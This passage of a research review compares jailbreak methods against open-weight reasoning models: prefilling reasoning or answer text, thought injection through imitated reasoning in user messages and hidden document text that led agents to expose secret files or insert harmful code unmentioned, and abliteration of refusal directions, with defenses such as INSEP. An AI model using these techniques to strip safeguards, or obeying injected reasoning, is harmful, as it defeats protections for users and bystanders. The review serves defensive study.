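| R1-Qwen3-8B | 14.5 → 95.0 | 8.4 → 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B (May 2025 version) | 83.2 → 99.4 | 53.6 → 96.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.8 → 92.2 | 14.0 → 74.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.2 → 96.1 | 16.2 → 55.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 → 97.8 | 27.9 → 81.6 |
| Qwen3-2507 Thinking, 4B | 1.1 → 69.8 | 1.1 → 25.7 |
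| Qwen3-2507 Thinking, 235B | 1.7 → 84.4 | 1.1 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking, 80B | 0.6 → 75.4 | 0.6 → 32.4 |
| GLM-4.7, 355B | 16.2 → 96.1 | 15.6 → 73.7 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8.9 → 100.0 | 7.8 → 91.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9 → 25.7 | 2.8 → 7.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6 → 25.1 | 0.6 → 17.3 |

Refusing harmful requests without a prefill did not predict resistance to one. Without a prefill, Kimi-K2-Thinking refused most requests on all 115 tries, but with prefilling it complied with every request at least once, and a single kind of prefill succeeded on 91.6% of them. DeepSeek-R1 already gave harmful responses to most requests without a prefill, which left little room for an increase. On StrongREJECT's 313 requests, however, prefilling raised R1's score from 21.7% to 90.1%. The size of the increase therefore depends on the test set as well as the model.

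The Qwen models from July 2025 onward were harder to attack than the original Qwen3 series, with five-try scores of 26% to 43%, compared with 53% to 82%. This improvement gives much less protection against an attacker who keeps trying.

Larger models were not generally more resistant. The distilled R1 models, which range from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, all had "any attack" scores between 95% and 98% with prefilling. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking series, the score rose with size, from 69.8% at 4B to 77.7% at 30B and 84.4% at 235B. Struppek and colleagues suggest that training data and methods matter more than the number of parameters.

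GPT-OSS was the clear exception in this test, but its low score applies only to general-purpose prefills. The researchers studied how GPT-OSS-120B reasoned about borderline requests and wrote an opening that imitated this style while accepting the request. The tailored opening succeeded on 92.2% of requests in the analysis channel, compared with 17.3% for the best general-purpose kind. The researchers had not refined the opening extensively, which suggests that the model detected unfamiliar styles of reasoning better than bad conclusions.

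A tailored opening also raised Qwen3-Next Thinking's five-try score from 32.4% to 54.8%. Closing the thinking block directly after that opening raised it to 83.8%.

### Comparing the placements

The FAR.AI team also ran experiments in which it closed the thinking block before adding the prefill, so the prefill began the answer. Each of these conditions has a matching run with no prefill. The table combines the results into four conditions and gives "any attack" scores on ClearHarm, in percent.

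| Model | Reasoning, no prefill | Block closed, no prefill | Reasoning prefill | Block closed and answer prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 74.9 | 84.4 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| R1-7B | 76.0 | 74.3 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| R1-32B | 77.1 | 8.4 | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 83.2 | 14.0 | 99.4 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.9 | 17.3 | 95.0 | 95.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9 | 8.9 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.9 | 12.8 | 25.7 | 99.4 |
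| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.6 | 29.6 | 25.1 | 100.0 |

Closing the thinking block without writing anything else cut R1-32B's score from 77.1% to 8.4%. Jiang and colleagues likewise found in 2025 that an empty thinking block made distilled R1 models much safer. They added no opening for the answer, so the models could begin with a refusal. When FAR.AI's prefills supplied the first words of the answer, the same model's score rose to 96.6%. Skipping the reasoning can therefore make a model safer in ordinary use and still leave it almost completely exposed to an answer prefill.

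The smallest R1 models did not become safer when the think block was closed, an apparent contradiction that may come mostly from the number of attempts. Jiang and colleagues found that 4.8% of R1-1.5B's responses to StrongREJECT requests were unsafe with an empty block. If each attempt independently carried that risk, at least one of 115 would produce an unsafe response more than 99% of the time. A large improvement in single responses can therefore disappear under the "any attack" score.

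Closing the block had the opposite effect on GPT-OSS. Even without a prefill, an empty analysis channel raised GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.6% to 29.6%. Ri and colleagues found the same contrast between model families when they scored only the answers and used no answer prefill. In their tests, thinking made Qwen3-8B more likely to comply with the requests and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse. OpenAI trained GPT-OSS to reason about safety policies before answering, so removing the reasoning probably removes much of its protection. Many other models seem to rely more on opening with a refusal.

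On GPT-OSS-120B, a general-purpose reasoning prefill alone succeeded on 25.1% of requests, and an empty analysis channel alone succeeded on 29.6%. Combining an empty channel with an answer prefill succeeded on all of them, and leaving out the analysis message altogether succeeded on 98.3%. Developers who test only the reasoning channel would miss this weakness.

The team has no separate results in this position for the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models and Qwen3-Next Thinking, which mostly ignored an inserted closing tag. When the tag followed a tailored opening, however, it did affect Qwen3-Next. The model may accept the end of a block more readily when the block contains plausible reasoning than when it is empty, but the researchers did not test this.

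For R1 and the original Qwen3 series, the "any attack" scores are too close to their maximum to show which placement is stronger. The five-try scores differ more, but neither placement scores higher on every model. Qwen3-14B scored 55.3% with a reasoning prefill and 89.4% with an answer prefill after a closed block, while the full DeepSeek-R1 scored 96.1% and 66.5%, respectively.

Part of the difference between the reasoning and answer prefills on Qwen3-14B comes from disagreement between the judges. With the prefill in the reasoning, one judge alone gave a five-try score of 91.1% and the other 98.3%, but they agreed on the same responses for only 55.3% of requests. With the prefill in the answer, the separate scores were 90.5% and 100%, and the joint score was 89.4%. The judges evidently found it harder to agree about reasoning traces, where harmful details may appear alongside doubts and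 warnings. The answer prefill's advantage is therefore uncertain for Qwen3-14B but much more certain for GPT-OSS, where both judges separately scored the answer prefill higher.

### Why the two studies' totals differ

Both teams found that text inserted into a model's output could overcome the safety training of every family they tested, and that a model's size did not reliably predict its resistance. Both also found GPT-OSS and Qwen3-Next Thinking among the hardest models to redirect while they could still reason. The teams used different prefills, requests and scoring rules, which makes these shared findings more convincing but means that their percentages are not directly comparable.

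The number of attempts explains much of the gap for GPT-OSS-120B. With thinking off, the Huawei passage succeeded on 35.2% of AdvBench requests in one attempt. At that rate, at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 89% of the time. FAR.AI's best five-try score for an answer prefill after an empty analysis channel was 90.5%, on different requests.

The content of the passage probably matters too. The Huawei team wrote its text to resemble the start of a reasoning trace, even when placing it at the start of the answer. In one published example, GPT-OSS-20B then reasoned in the final channel and produced some harmful material before it noted the problem and refused. Many of FAR.AI's openings look more like the start of an ordinary answer, so they are probably less likely to prompt the model to resume reasoning.

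The choice of judge can change a result even more than the number of tries. When GPT-OSS-120B reasoned normally with no prefill, Qwen3Guard alone marked 46.9% of ClearHarm requests as successes in 115 tries. GPT-OSS-Safeguard, OpenAI's safety classifier, marked 7.8%, and the two agreed on 0.6%. The judges disagreed even on Qwen3-Next Instruct, which has no separate reasoning trace. The corresponding figures were 69.8%, 11.2% and 7.3%.

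Li and colleagues relied on Qwen3Guard alone, so some of their absolute rates may be too high. But Qwen3Guard found no harmful responses from GPT-OSS-120B on AdvBench with thinking on, so it did not flag refusals as harmful everywhere. The two teams also used different requests and may have converted Qwen3Guard's labels into scores differently. Any overcounting should affect the comparison between the two positions less, since the same classifier judged both.

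The studies also differ on where harm appears in Qwen3-Next Thinking. Struppek and colleagues found it almost entirely in the trace, but in the Huawei results 7.4% of the model's answers were unsafe, compared with 4.2% of its traces. The Huawei requests often included a second jailbreak, which may have led the model to accept a disguised request without writing anything alarming in its reasoning.

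Neither study systematically tested prefilling both the reasoning and the start of the answer. The closest test was FAR.AI's attack on Qwen3-Next Thinking, which supplied tailored reasoning and closed the reasoning block but let the model generate the whole answer.

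## September to November 2026: injected reasoning with and without an opening for the answer

Brůna and colleagues at Uppsala University and AI Sweden tested injected reasoning, an answer prefill (a supplied opening for the answer), and both together on the same requests. Injected reasoning had almost no effect by itself, but it made the answer prefill much more effective.

### Six conditions and three models

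The team gave each model 100 AdvBench requests under six conditions, for a planned total of 1,800 responses. The answer had no supplied opening, a fixed phrase of agreement that broke off mid-sentence, or an opening that named the requested task. The team tested each of these with and without a supplied reasoning trace. Wizard-Vicuna-30B, an older chat model with no safety training, wrote a separate trace for each request. The researchers ended every trace with the same complete sentence to discourage the target model from reasoning further.

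DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, was the only open-weight model of the three and the only one whose service had a field for reasoning. For Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Haiku 4.5, the trace went at the start of the answer, inside added think tags, so only the DeepSeek results come from text placed in a real reasoning channel.

In each table cell, the first number is the percentage of hits, or sufficiently harmful responses. The second is the percentage of partial hits, in which the model wrote more than one harmful sentence and then stopped. The attack success rate counts only hits. Two Gemini cells have 99 and 97 responses because the service returned no usable text for the rest.

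| Supplied reasoning | Opening of the answer | Gemini 3 Flash Preview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| No | Fixed phrase | 78 / 1 | 19 / 22 | 1 / 2 |
| No | Names the task | 83 / 0 | 56 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
| Yes | None | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Yes | Fixed phrase | 99 / 0 | 65 / 3 | 1 / 8 |
| Yes | Names the task | 97 / 0 | 76 / 1 | 0 / 5 |

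Injected reasoning alone produced one hit in 300 responses, the same as no attack. But these were single attempts, and zero hits in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which could be enough for an attacker who retries many times.

The partial hits show that adding the reasoning raised DeepSeek's rate from 19% to 65% in two ways: it wrote something harmful more often, and it stopped early less often. With only the fixed phrase, it wrote something harmful in 41% of its responses but stopped early in more than half of those. With the reasoning as well, it wrote something harmful in 68% and rarely stopped early.

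The fixed phrase commits the model to helping but doesn't specify the task, and the reasoning may supply that detail. An opening that names the task leaves less for the reasoning to add, which would explain why the reasoning added only 20 points with that opening. The remaining 11-point difference between the two openings could be chance.

Brůna and colleagues expected models with an exposed reasoning channel to resist answer prefills better, and they take DeepSeek's lower rates as partial support. This is weak evidence because they compared one model of each kind, the two models had different training, and Google's service leaves its safety filter off by default for Gemini 3.

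Claude's hit rate never passed 1%, which the researchers take as a sign that developers can fix the weakness. They suggest that Claude may recognize inserted text, but they did not test this. Earlier work found that detection barely correlated with resistance. Because Claude's weights are private, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the model's training from that of any safeguards in Anthropic's service.

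### Finished and unfinished sentences

The researchers attribute the failure of reasoning alone to where the supplied text ends. Suppose a model tends to decline requests for poems. If the supplied text ends "I have planned the poem and am ready to start", the next sentence can still be an apology. If it ends "Here is a poem about the", the next word has to be something like "ocean", because an apology would be ungrammatical.

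In symbols, let $h$ be all the text so far and $R$ the set of tokens that could begin a refusal. The chance that the model starts to refuse is

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{v \in R} P_M(v \mid h).$$

On this account, the chance is substantial after a finished sentence and close to zero after an unfinished one. Brůna and colleagues did not measure this chance. They describe the choice of next token after a finished sentence as broad, but the results suggest it was narrower. If a harmful answer had been a realistic option at that point, more than one of the 300 responses should have contained one. Most likely, nearly all the probability went to openings that led to refusals, perhaps in varied wording.

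*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) provides some independent support for the account. It compared complete harmful questions with versions that broke off mid-sentence, using Llama, Gemma and Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The unfinished versions drew more harmful text from every model, and refusals usually appeared only after the model had completed the sentence. However, some kinds of unfinished wording made the models safer than a complete question did, so breaking off mid-sentence is not enough by itself to draw out more harmful text. The unfinished text was also in the user's message, not in the model's turn.

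Kim and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse mid-sentence. The training clearly helped with a few wordings, but made little difference or worsened results with others. The same training made Qwen3-4B produce harmful text more often. Recovery training may have similar trouble with unfamiliar answer openings, though this method was much simpler than RECAP's.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* tested how different response openings affect Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers to harmful requests. When an unfinished opening promised a poem, the model almost never refused, but it gave no harmful instructions. With the usual agreeable opening, 47% of responses contained harmful instructions. An unfinished opening can thus prevent a refusal whatever its subject, but the subject determines whether the rest of the response is harmful.

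The same experiments show that grammar isn't the only factor. When the researchers strengthened the model's internal signal of harm, refusals returned in 86% of cases after a one-word opening but in only 6% to 12% after a long, specific one. Neither opening was a complete sentence, but the longer one had committed the model further to a particular answer, which seems to have a separate effect.

### How to test the explanation

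The fixed phrase added to the supplied reasoning did three things at once: it expressed agreement, supplied the start of the answer, and ended mid-sentence. The shallow-alignment account from 2024 predicts the same result without relying on the unfinished sentence, because refusal training mostly affects the first words of an answer, and the model still generates those words itself when only reasoning is supplied.

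Two more conditions would help to separate these explanations. In the first, the supplied opening would agree to the request in a complete sentence. In the second, the supplied reasoning would stop mid-sentence with the thinking block still open. If refusals drop because the supplied text is grammatically unfinished, they should stay common in the first condition and become rarer in the second, at least until the model finishes the sentence.

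A researcher could also measure the model's preferences directly, since DeepSeek V4 Flash's weights are public. Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, compared the scores a model gives to refusing and agreeing tokens at its first step. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, follow a similar margin through the whole response:

$$S_t = \mu_{\text{comply}}(t) - \mu_{\text{refuse}}(t).$$

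Each $\mu$ is the average score of the ten highest-scoring tokens from a fixed list, with one list for compliance and another for refusal. A positive $S_t$ favors compliance. Across 720 attacked responses from four open-weight models, the average margin over the first five tokens separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.77.

If the unfinished-sentence account is right, the margin should be negative after the finished trace and positive after the fixed phrase. It should also dip wherever the model completes a sentence, because the model could then refuse again. A general tendency to continue text would not obviously produce such dips. DeepSeek's partial hits are at least consistent with these dips. In one published response, the model starts a harmful answer and then writes, "But wait, this is a terrible idea."

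The fixed word lists tracked internal refusal signals poorly in one of the four models that Park and colleagues tested. The measurement also requires scores for every listed token, so it does not work with hosted services that return only the few most likely tokens.

### When supplied reasoning was enough

RECAP's full-trace test, like the DeepSeek experiment, replaced the whole trace and let the model write the answer, but the results were very different. After ordinary reinforcement learning, R1-8B gave unsafe answers to 93 of 313 StrongREJECT requests (30%) and R1-14B to 83 (27%). DeepSeek V4 Flash gave none in 100. A finished trace may allow a refusal, but some models evidently still do not refuse.

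Model size is an unlikely cause, even though DeepSeek V4 Flash is at least 20 times larger than either R1 model. R1-14B did only three points better than R1-8B, and Struppek and colleagues found that larger models in the same family were generally no harder to attack. Safety training is a more likely cause. Yamaguchi and colleagues note that DeepSeek documented no safety training for the distilled R1 models themselves. The reinforcement learning in the RECAP comparison used only 1,000 harmful requests, and the models always generated their own reasoning, so they got little training in rejecting reasoning from another source.

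The source of the trace could matter as much. In the RECAP paper's other tests, the unsafe text came from R1-1.5B, which learned to reason from the same teacher as the models under attack. If the full traces also came from R1-1.5B, they would have resembled those models' own reasoning. Wizard-Vicuna-30B is not a reasoning model, and its traces were probably very different from DeepSeek's.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) gives strong evidence that such familiarity matters. The attack puts imitation reasoning in the user's message. On StrongREJECT, it succeeded about 60% of the time against six OpenAI models that complied with at most 4% of the plain requests. When another model rephrased the imitation to remove the target's characteristic style but kept the argument, success fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd arguments worked nearly as well as plausible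 ones (60% versus 63%).

An unfamiliar voice cannot be the whole explanation, because the same Wizard-Vicuna traces raised DeepSeek's success rate by 46 points once the fixed phrase was in place, which shows that the model was using their content. The traces may only be able to change the model's decision to refuse if their voice is more familiar or its safety training is weaker.

The choice of requests probably explains less. Most requests in both test sets are plainly worded, and the R1 models answered at least 96% of the StrongREJECT requests safely when they wrote their own reasoning. AdvBench dates from 2023 and is widely used, so the developers of the newer models may have trained on it or on similar requests, which would make refusals there unusually firm.

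The difference in judges is the least likely cause of the gap. GPT-4o scored the RECAP answers and agreed well with human raters on a sample from the paper's other tests. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged the newer experiment on a stricter scale that counts only full hits. But the reasoning-only conditions had no partial hits either, so counting them would not have closed the gap.

Traces and requests can also affect the score jointly. Zhang and colleagues found much lower scores with disguised requests, which suggests such an effect. Giving R1-8B the Wizard-Vicuna traces, and giving DeepSeek V4 Flash traces written in its own style, would show whether the difference comes from the model or the text.

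### Imitation reasoning in a user's message

Attackers who cannot write in the model's turn can still imitate its reasoning in text that it reads. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (November 2026), Illendula, Livingston and colleagues tested this method, which they called thought injection, at the University of Texas at Austin. They put a fictional database of 150 bank customers in the system prompt, with rules against sharing personal details. The attacker controlled one user message, which contained a short piece of imitation reasoning followed by a request for the data.

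The researchers wrote 100 such messages and ran each ten times with think tags around the imitation reasoning and ten times without. A run counted as a leak if any complete value from the database appeared in the model's reasoning or answer. Each cell in the table covers 1,000 runs. None of the runs involved an agent, meaning a model that can take actions through tools.

| Runs that leaked data | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
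|---|---|---|---|
| Without think tags | 3.8% | 9.8% | 11.8% |
| With think tags | 13.4% | 13.5% | 10.6% |

The tags more than tripled leaks on GLM-5.3-Flash and made no clear difference on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The increase on Qwen3.8-27B is less certain than one might expect from 1,000 runs, because ten runs of one message provide less evidence than runs of ten different messages.

About a fifth of all leaks appeared only in the reasoning, where a filter that reads answers would miss them. Illendula and colleagues warn that removing tags can move leaks into the reasoning, since the share of reasoning-only leaks was higher without tags. They report that share for two models, and the counts support the warning on only one. Without tags, reasoning-only leaks rose from about 18 to 33 on Qwen3.8-27B. On GLM-5.3-Flash they fell from about 19 to 11, and their share grew only because other leaks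 fell faster.

### Hidden text in a document

The Texas team's agent experiment used two other models, MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.2. The agent had to summarize a business document containing hidden text meant to make it either open a network connection that exposed secret files or insert a harmful change into shared code. The hidden text was written either as reasoning in the style of one of the two models or as ordinary instructions from a user. The researchers read every transcript and counted only attacks that the agent carried out completely. The table gives success rates in percent, each from 50 runs, with think tags before the slash and without them after it.

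| Style of the hidden text | MiniMax-M2.5, connection | MiniMax-M2.5, code | GLM-5.2, connection | GLM-5.2, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax's reasoning | 42 / 8 | 50 / 10 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| GLM's reasoning | 20 / 6 | 14 / 2 | 16 / 2 | 0 / 0 |
| A user's instructions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Each attack that worked was most effective with tagged text in the target's own style, except for a single success against GLM-5.2 on the code task. Text in the target's style also contained the target's own plan for the task, so the plan may explain part of the effect. The attacks were also hard to notice. When GLM-5.2 read tagged text in its own style on the connection task, none of its 50 final answers mentioned the hidden text.

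These results partly conflict with those of Ye and colleagues, who trained classifiers to detect from a model's internal state whether it was treating text as its own reasoning. In one conversation, GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning scored 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% inside a user's tags, which suggests that style mattered far more than tags. On MiniMax-M2.5, however, think tags made text in the model's own style about five times as successful. The importance of the tags may vary between models, as it did in the database test.

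### What an attacker loses without control of decoding

An outsider's text remains inside a user message or a document, and the model still writes its own reasoning and chooses the first word of its answer. The Huawei comparison is the best measure of how much this weakens an attack, because it tested the same words in the user's message and in the model's output. With thinking off, the stronger passage raised the attack success rate about eight times as much in the output as in the message. The leak rates in the Texas study are also low, but they measure a different kind of failure and cannot be compared directly with prefilling results.

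An attacker who can write only the user's message can make up for much of that limitation by convincingly imitating the model's reasoning. Ye and colleagues succeeded more than 80% of the time this way against the two GPT-OSS models. General-purpose prefills placed in the same models' reasoning had succeeded on only about a quarter of a different set of requests, even with 115 tries each. For these models, the style of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than its position. The attacker still cannot choose how the answer opens, which on DeepSeek V4 Flash raised the success rate from zero to 65%.

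## What prefilling adds when the weights can be edited

Anyone who can prefill a model on their own computer can also change its weights. They can fine-tune it on harmful examples or use abliteration, which edits the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse. The changed model then answers harmful requests without a prefill. Training a model to resist prefilling may therefore protect very little, since an attacker who fails with a prefill can edit the weights instead.

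### How abliteration works

Abliteration builds on a 2024 finding that refusals in many chat models depend largely on one direction in the model's internal state. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, describe how an attacker finds it. The attacker runs the model on a group of harmful requests and a group of harmless ones, then averages the hidden representations at the last token of each group. The refusal direction $r$ at a given layer is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

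$$r = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}.$$

In the basic edit, the attacker replaces each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the model's internal state with

$$W' = (I - r r^{\top})\,W,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, so that nothing the matrix writes lies along $r$. If a hidden representation had only two numbers and $r$ were $(1, 0)$, an output of $(3, 4)$ would become $(0, 4)$.

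Kuo and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to find the direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, the edit raised the attack success rate on BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, from 13% to 85%. Prefilling a stock phrase of agreement raised it only to 20%. The comparison favors the edit because it counted as a success if any of 96 edited versions gave a harmful response, while prefilling was tried once with one phrase. Struppek and colleagues had reached 93.3% on the same model with a better prefilled opening and five tries, though they used different requests.

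Combining the two attacks can also work better than using either alone. On a 3B Llama model, prefilling alone succeeded on 37% of requests, the edit alone on 59%, and both together on 89%. On the 8B model, adding the prefill to the edit raised the success rate by only one percentage point.

### Edited models and prefilled models compared

Struppek and colleagues ran each ClearHarm request five times, without a prefill, on published abliterated versions of three models. The attack success rate was 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. They describe these rates as roughly equal to those from prefilling with all 115 attempts. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, abliteration succeeded far more often than the best general-purpose prefill did in five tries, but slightly less often than the tailored prefill followed by a closed thinking block.

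The team also compared the quality of the harmful answers. For each request, they chose the most helpful prefilled response and the most helpful response from the edited model, as rated by their two judge models, favoring longer ones. GPT-5.2 then compared the pair for clarity, completeness and depth, in both orders. It preferred the prefilled response in 86.9% of pairs for GPT-OSS-120B, but the edited model's response in 85.8% of pairs for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Tailored prefills raised the share of pairs in which it preferred the prefilled response on the Thinking model from 7.8% to 28.5%.

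Some of this difference may come from how the models were edited. The edited GPT-OSS came from a different publisher than the two edited Qwen models, and a poorly done edit can damage a model's answers. Selecting the best response probably also favored prefilling, because the prefilled response could be chosen from many more attempts. This makes prefilling's lead on GPT-OSS less convincing and strengthens the evidence for the edited Qwen models' lead.

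### What a prefill costs in capability

To measure how much ability a prefilled model loses, Struppek and colleagues added prefills to harmless test questions. GPT-OSS-120B normally solved 96.2% of the MATH-500 problems. With an empty analysis channel, almost every general-purpose prefill lowered its accuracy, by 10 to 54 percentage points. Imitated system messages, the most effective attack on average, lowered accuracy by 17.4 points, and invented citations reduced it by 37.7. Since the channel was empty in every case, the wording of the prefill must account for much of the spread. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by an average of 14.8 points from a baseline of 70.3%.

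A prefill matched to the model's own style of reasoning lowered its score by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. It left the analysis channel open, so the model could still reason before answering. Harmful responses with this prefill averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general-purpose prefills. Most prefills lowered Qwen3-Next's MATH-500 score little or not at all.

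The team gives no matching scores for the edited models, but other studies suggest that abliteration often reduces capability only slightly. Kuo and colleagues found that it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.0% to 67.0%. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, edited ten models by several methods. Each of the 42 edited versions took five tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and following instructions, and the changes in their average scores ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Young ran the tests with reasoning turned off, so the results don't show how editing affects long reasoning.

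How much lost reasoning matters depends on what the attacker wants. A model mostly has to recall a fact to say when a bridge opened, but planning a timetable for the trains that cross it involves many choices that constrain each other, and one early mistake can spoil the rest. Struppek and colleagues argue that many harmful requests resemble the first task. Most of the requests they tested did, and they did not test highly specialized ones. Their near-perfect success rates with an empty analysis channel are therefore weaker evidence about misuse that involves long technical work, such as writing and debugging a large program. An attacker would have more use for a tailored prefill or an edited model in that kind of work.

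### Effort, skill and hardware

The table compares what each attack requires. The abliteration figures come from Young and from Kuo and colleagues, and the fine-tuning figures come from Qi and colleagues' 2024 experiment on Llama-2 7B.

| | Prefilling | Abliteration | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Opening words for each request | 128 to 400 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones | 100 harmful examples |
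| Computing | Only what it takes to run the model | Minutes for a basic edit, or an automated search over 100 trial edits | Six updates to the parameters, using gradients |
| Skill | A few lines of code and knowledge of the template | An automated tool, or none with a ready-made edited model | Ability to run training software |

None of these studies timed all three attacks on the same model. Young used a single GPU to edit models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the 4B and 7B models fit on a consumer card with 24 GB of memory. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) describes public abliteration tools, rather than fine-tuning, as the easy way to remove refusals.

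The easiest route may be to download a model that someone else has edited. Young tested eight such models on 972 harmful requests. One version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of them and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, compared with 89.9% and 84.1% for the original models. Average capability stayed within a point of the originals. Young's own edits of the same two models, each the best of a 100-trial search, still refused at least 14.0% and 10.8%. A good edit can take some skill to make, but only one person has to make it for others to download. Counting refusals overstates the harm somewhat, because a second classifier found that about a quarter of the non-refusals across Young's larger edited models were harmless.

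Prefilling works on a new model before anyone has published an edited version, and on hosted services that accept prefilled text but give customers no access to the weights.

### Training against both attacks

In November 2026, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, proposed a defense that trains a model against abliteration and prefilling together. The researchers, at J.P. Morgan, wanted to make the refusal direction hard to find. If $p$ is a request's position along the direction that an attacker would estimate, they measure how well that direction separates harmful requests from harmless ones as

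$$d = \frac{(\bar{p}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{p}_{\text{harmless}})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{harmful}}) + \operatorname{Var}(p_{\text{harmless}})}.$$

With averages of 3 and 1 and variances of 0.5 each, $d$ is 4. If the averages move to 2.1 and 1.9, it falls to 0.04, and the attacker's estimate carries little information about refusal. The training minimizes

$$\lambda_d \frac{d}{d_0} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R} + \lambda_c \mathcal{C} + \lambda_p \mathcal{P},$$

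where $d_0$ is the separation before training and each $\lambda$ is a weight. The terms $\mathcal{R}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ preserve the model's existing refusals and its helpful answers. The prefill term, $\mathcal{P}$, is a form of the 2024 recovery training that uses agreeable openings instead of partial harmful answers. The opening changes at every step and comes from a pool of 86.

The researchers tested eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, using prefilled openings that were not in the training pool. The table gives the average harm scores, which a classifier assigned on a scale from 0 to 1.

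| Attack | No added defense | INSEP |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 0.339 | 0.036 |
| Basic abliteration | 0.455 | 0.080 |
| Abliteration with an offset | 0.462 | 0.104 |
| Abliteration of several directions | 0.418 | 0.113 |
| Heretic, an automated abliteration tool | 0.820 | 0.081 |

The low prefilling score shows that the training carried over to unfamiliar openings, though the openings in both sets were agreeable. All of them began the model's response, and the study did not separately test a supplied reasoning trace.

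To see what each part contributed, the team retrained Qwen2.5-7B without the prefill term and then without the separation term.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Prefilling | Basic abliteration | Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defense | 0.101 | 0.801 | 0.847 |
| Full INSEP | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.076 |
| Without the prefill term | 0.062 | 0.270 | 0.181 |
| Without the separation term | 0.010 | 0.381 | 0.439 |

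Without the separation term, the model resisted prefilling very well but remained much easier to abliterate. Without the prefill term, harm rose under both prefilling and the weight edits, possibly because an edited model often starts by agreeing, much as a prefilled one does, and training it to refuse after such a start gives it another chance to refuse. The result comes from three training runs on one model, and the researchers did not test this explanation.

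Training only against abliteration can make a model more vulnerable to prefilling. ReFAT, an earlier defense trained this way, raised prefilling's harm score on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.101 to 0.532. Adding INSEP's prefill term to ReFAT's training lowered the score to 0.199, which is still higher than with no defense.

INSEP has several weak points. On Mistral-7B, prefilling still scored 0.231 and the weight edits scored between 0.268 and 0.373. On Llama-3.2-1B, an attacker who searched several token positions for the refusal direction raised the worst score to 0.328. A longer version of the training that covered those positions lowered it to 0.133. The defense also made Phi-4 refuse about 22% of harmless test requests, up from about 10%.

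Fine-tuning defeated the defense almost completely. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, the defended Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.717 and the undefended one 0.727. None of the other six defenses that Brugere and colleagues tested did much better against fine-tuning, which they treat as a separate threat and leave out of their main comparison.

### How much prefill resistance is worth

There is a good case for making prefill resistance a minimum standard for every open-weight model. Brugere and colleagues include prefilling in their tests because it is widely available and takes fewer resources than editing the weights. Resistance also takes little training, since INSEP took 150 steps and the 2024 version used 256 harmful requests. It protects hosted services that accept prefilled text, and it may make abliteration less effective if the result on Qwen2.5-7B holds for other models.

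The opposing case is that a determined attacker will use whichever attack still works. Other defenses against weight changes are only partly effective. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) reports a method that raised refusal after abliteration by 2.16 points on Llama-3-8B and 14.70 on Gemma-2-9B. Kuo and colleagues combined a defense against fine-tuning with one against abliteration on Llama-3.1-8B, but fine-tuning still succeeded on 43.0% of requests and abliteration on 67.0%. They conclude that training a model to refuse cannot be enough while the harmful knowledge remains in its weights.

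The second argument is currently stronger for people running a popular model locally, because if a prefill fails, they can often download an edited version that almost never refuses. Prefill resistance matters more when people use a hosted service or a model that nobody has yet edited well. It would also matter more for local models if developers found a reliable defense against weight changes, because prefilling could otherwise get around that defense.
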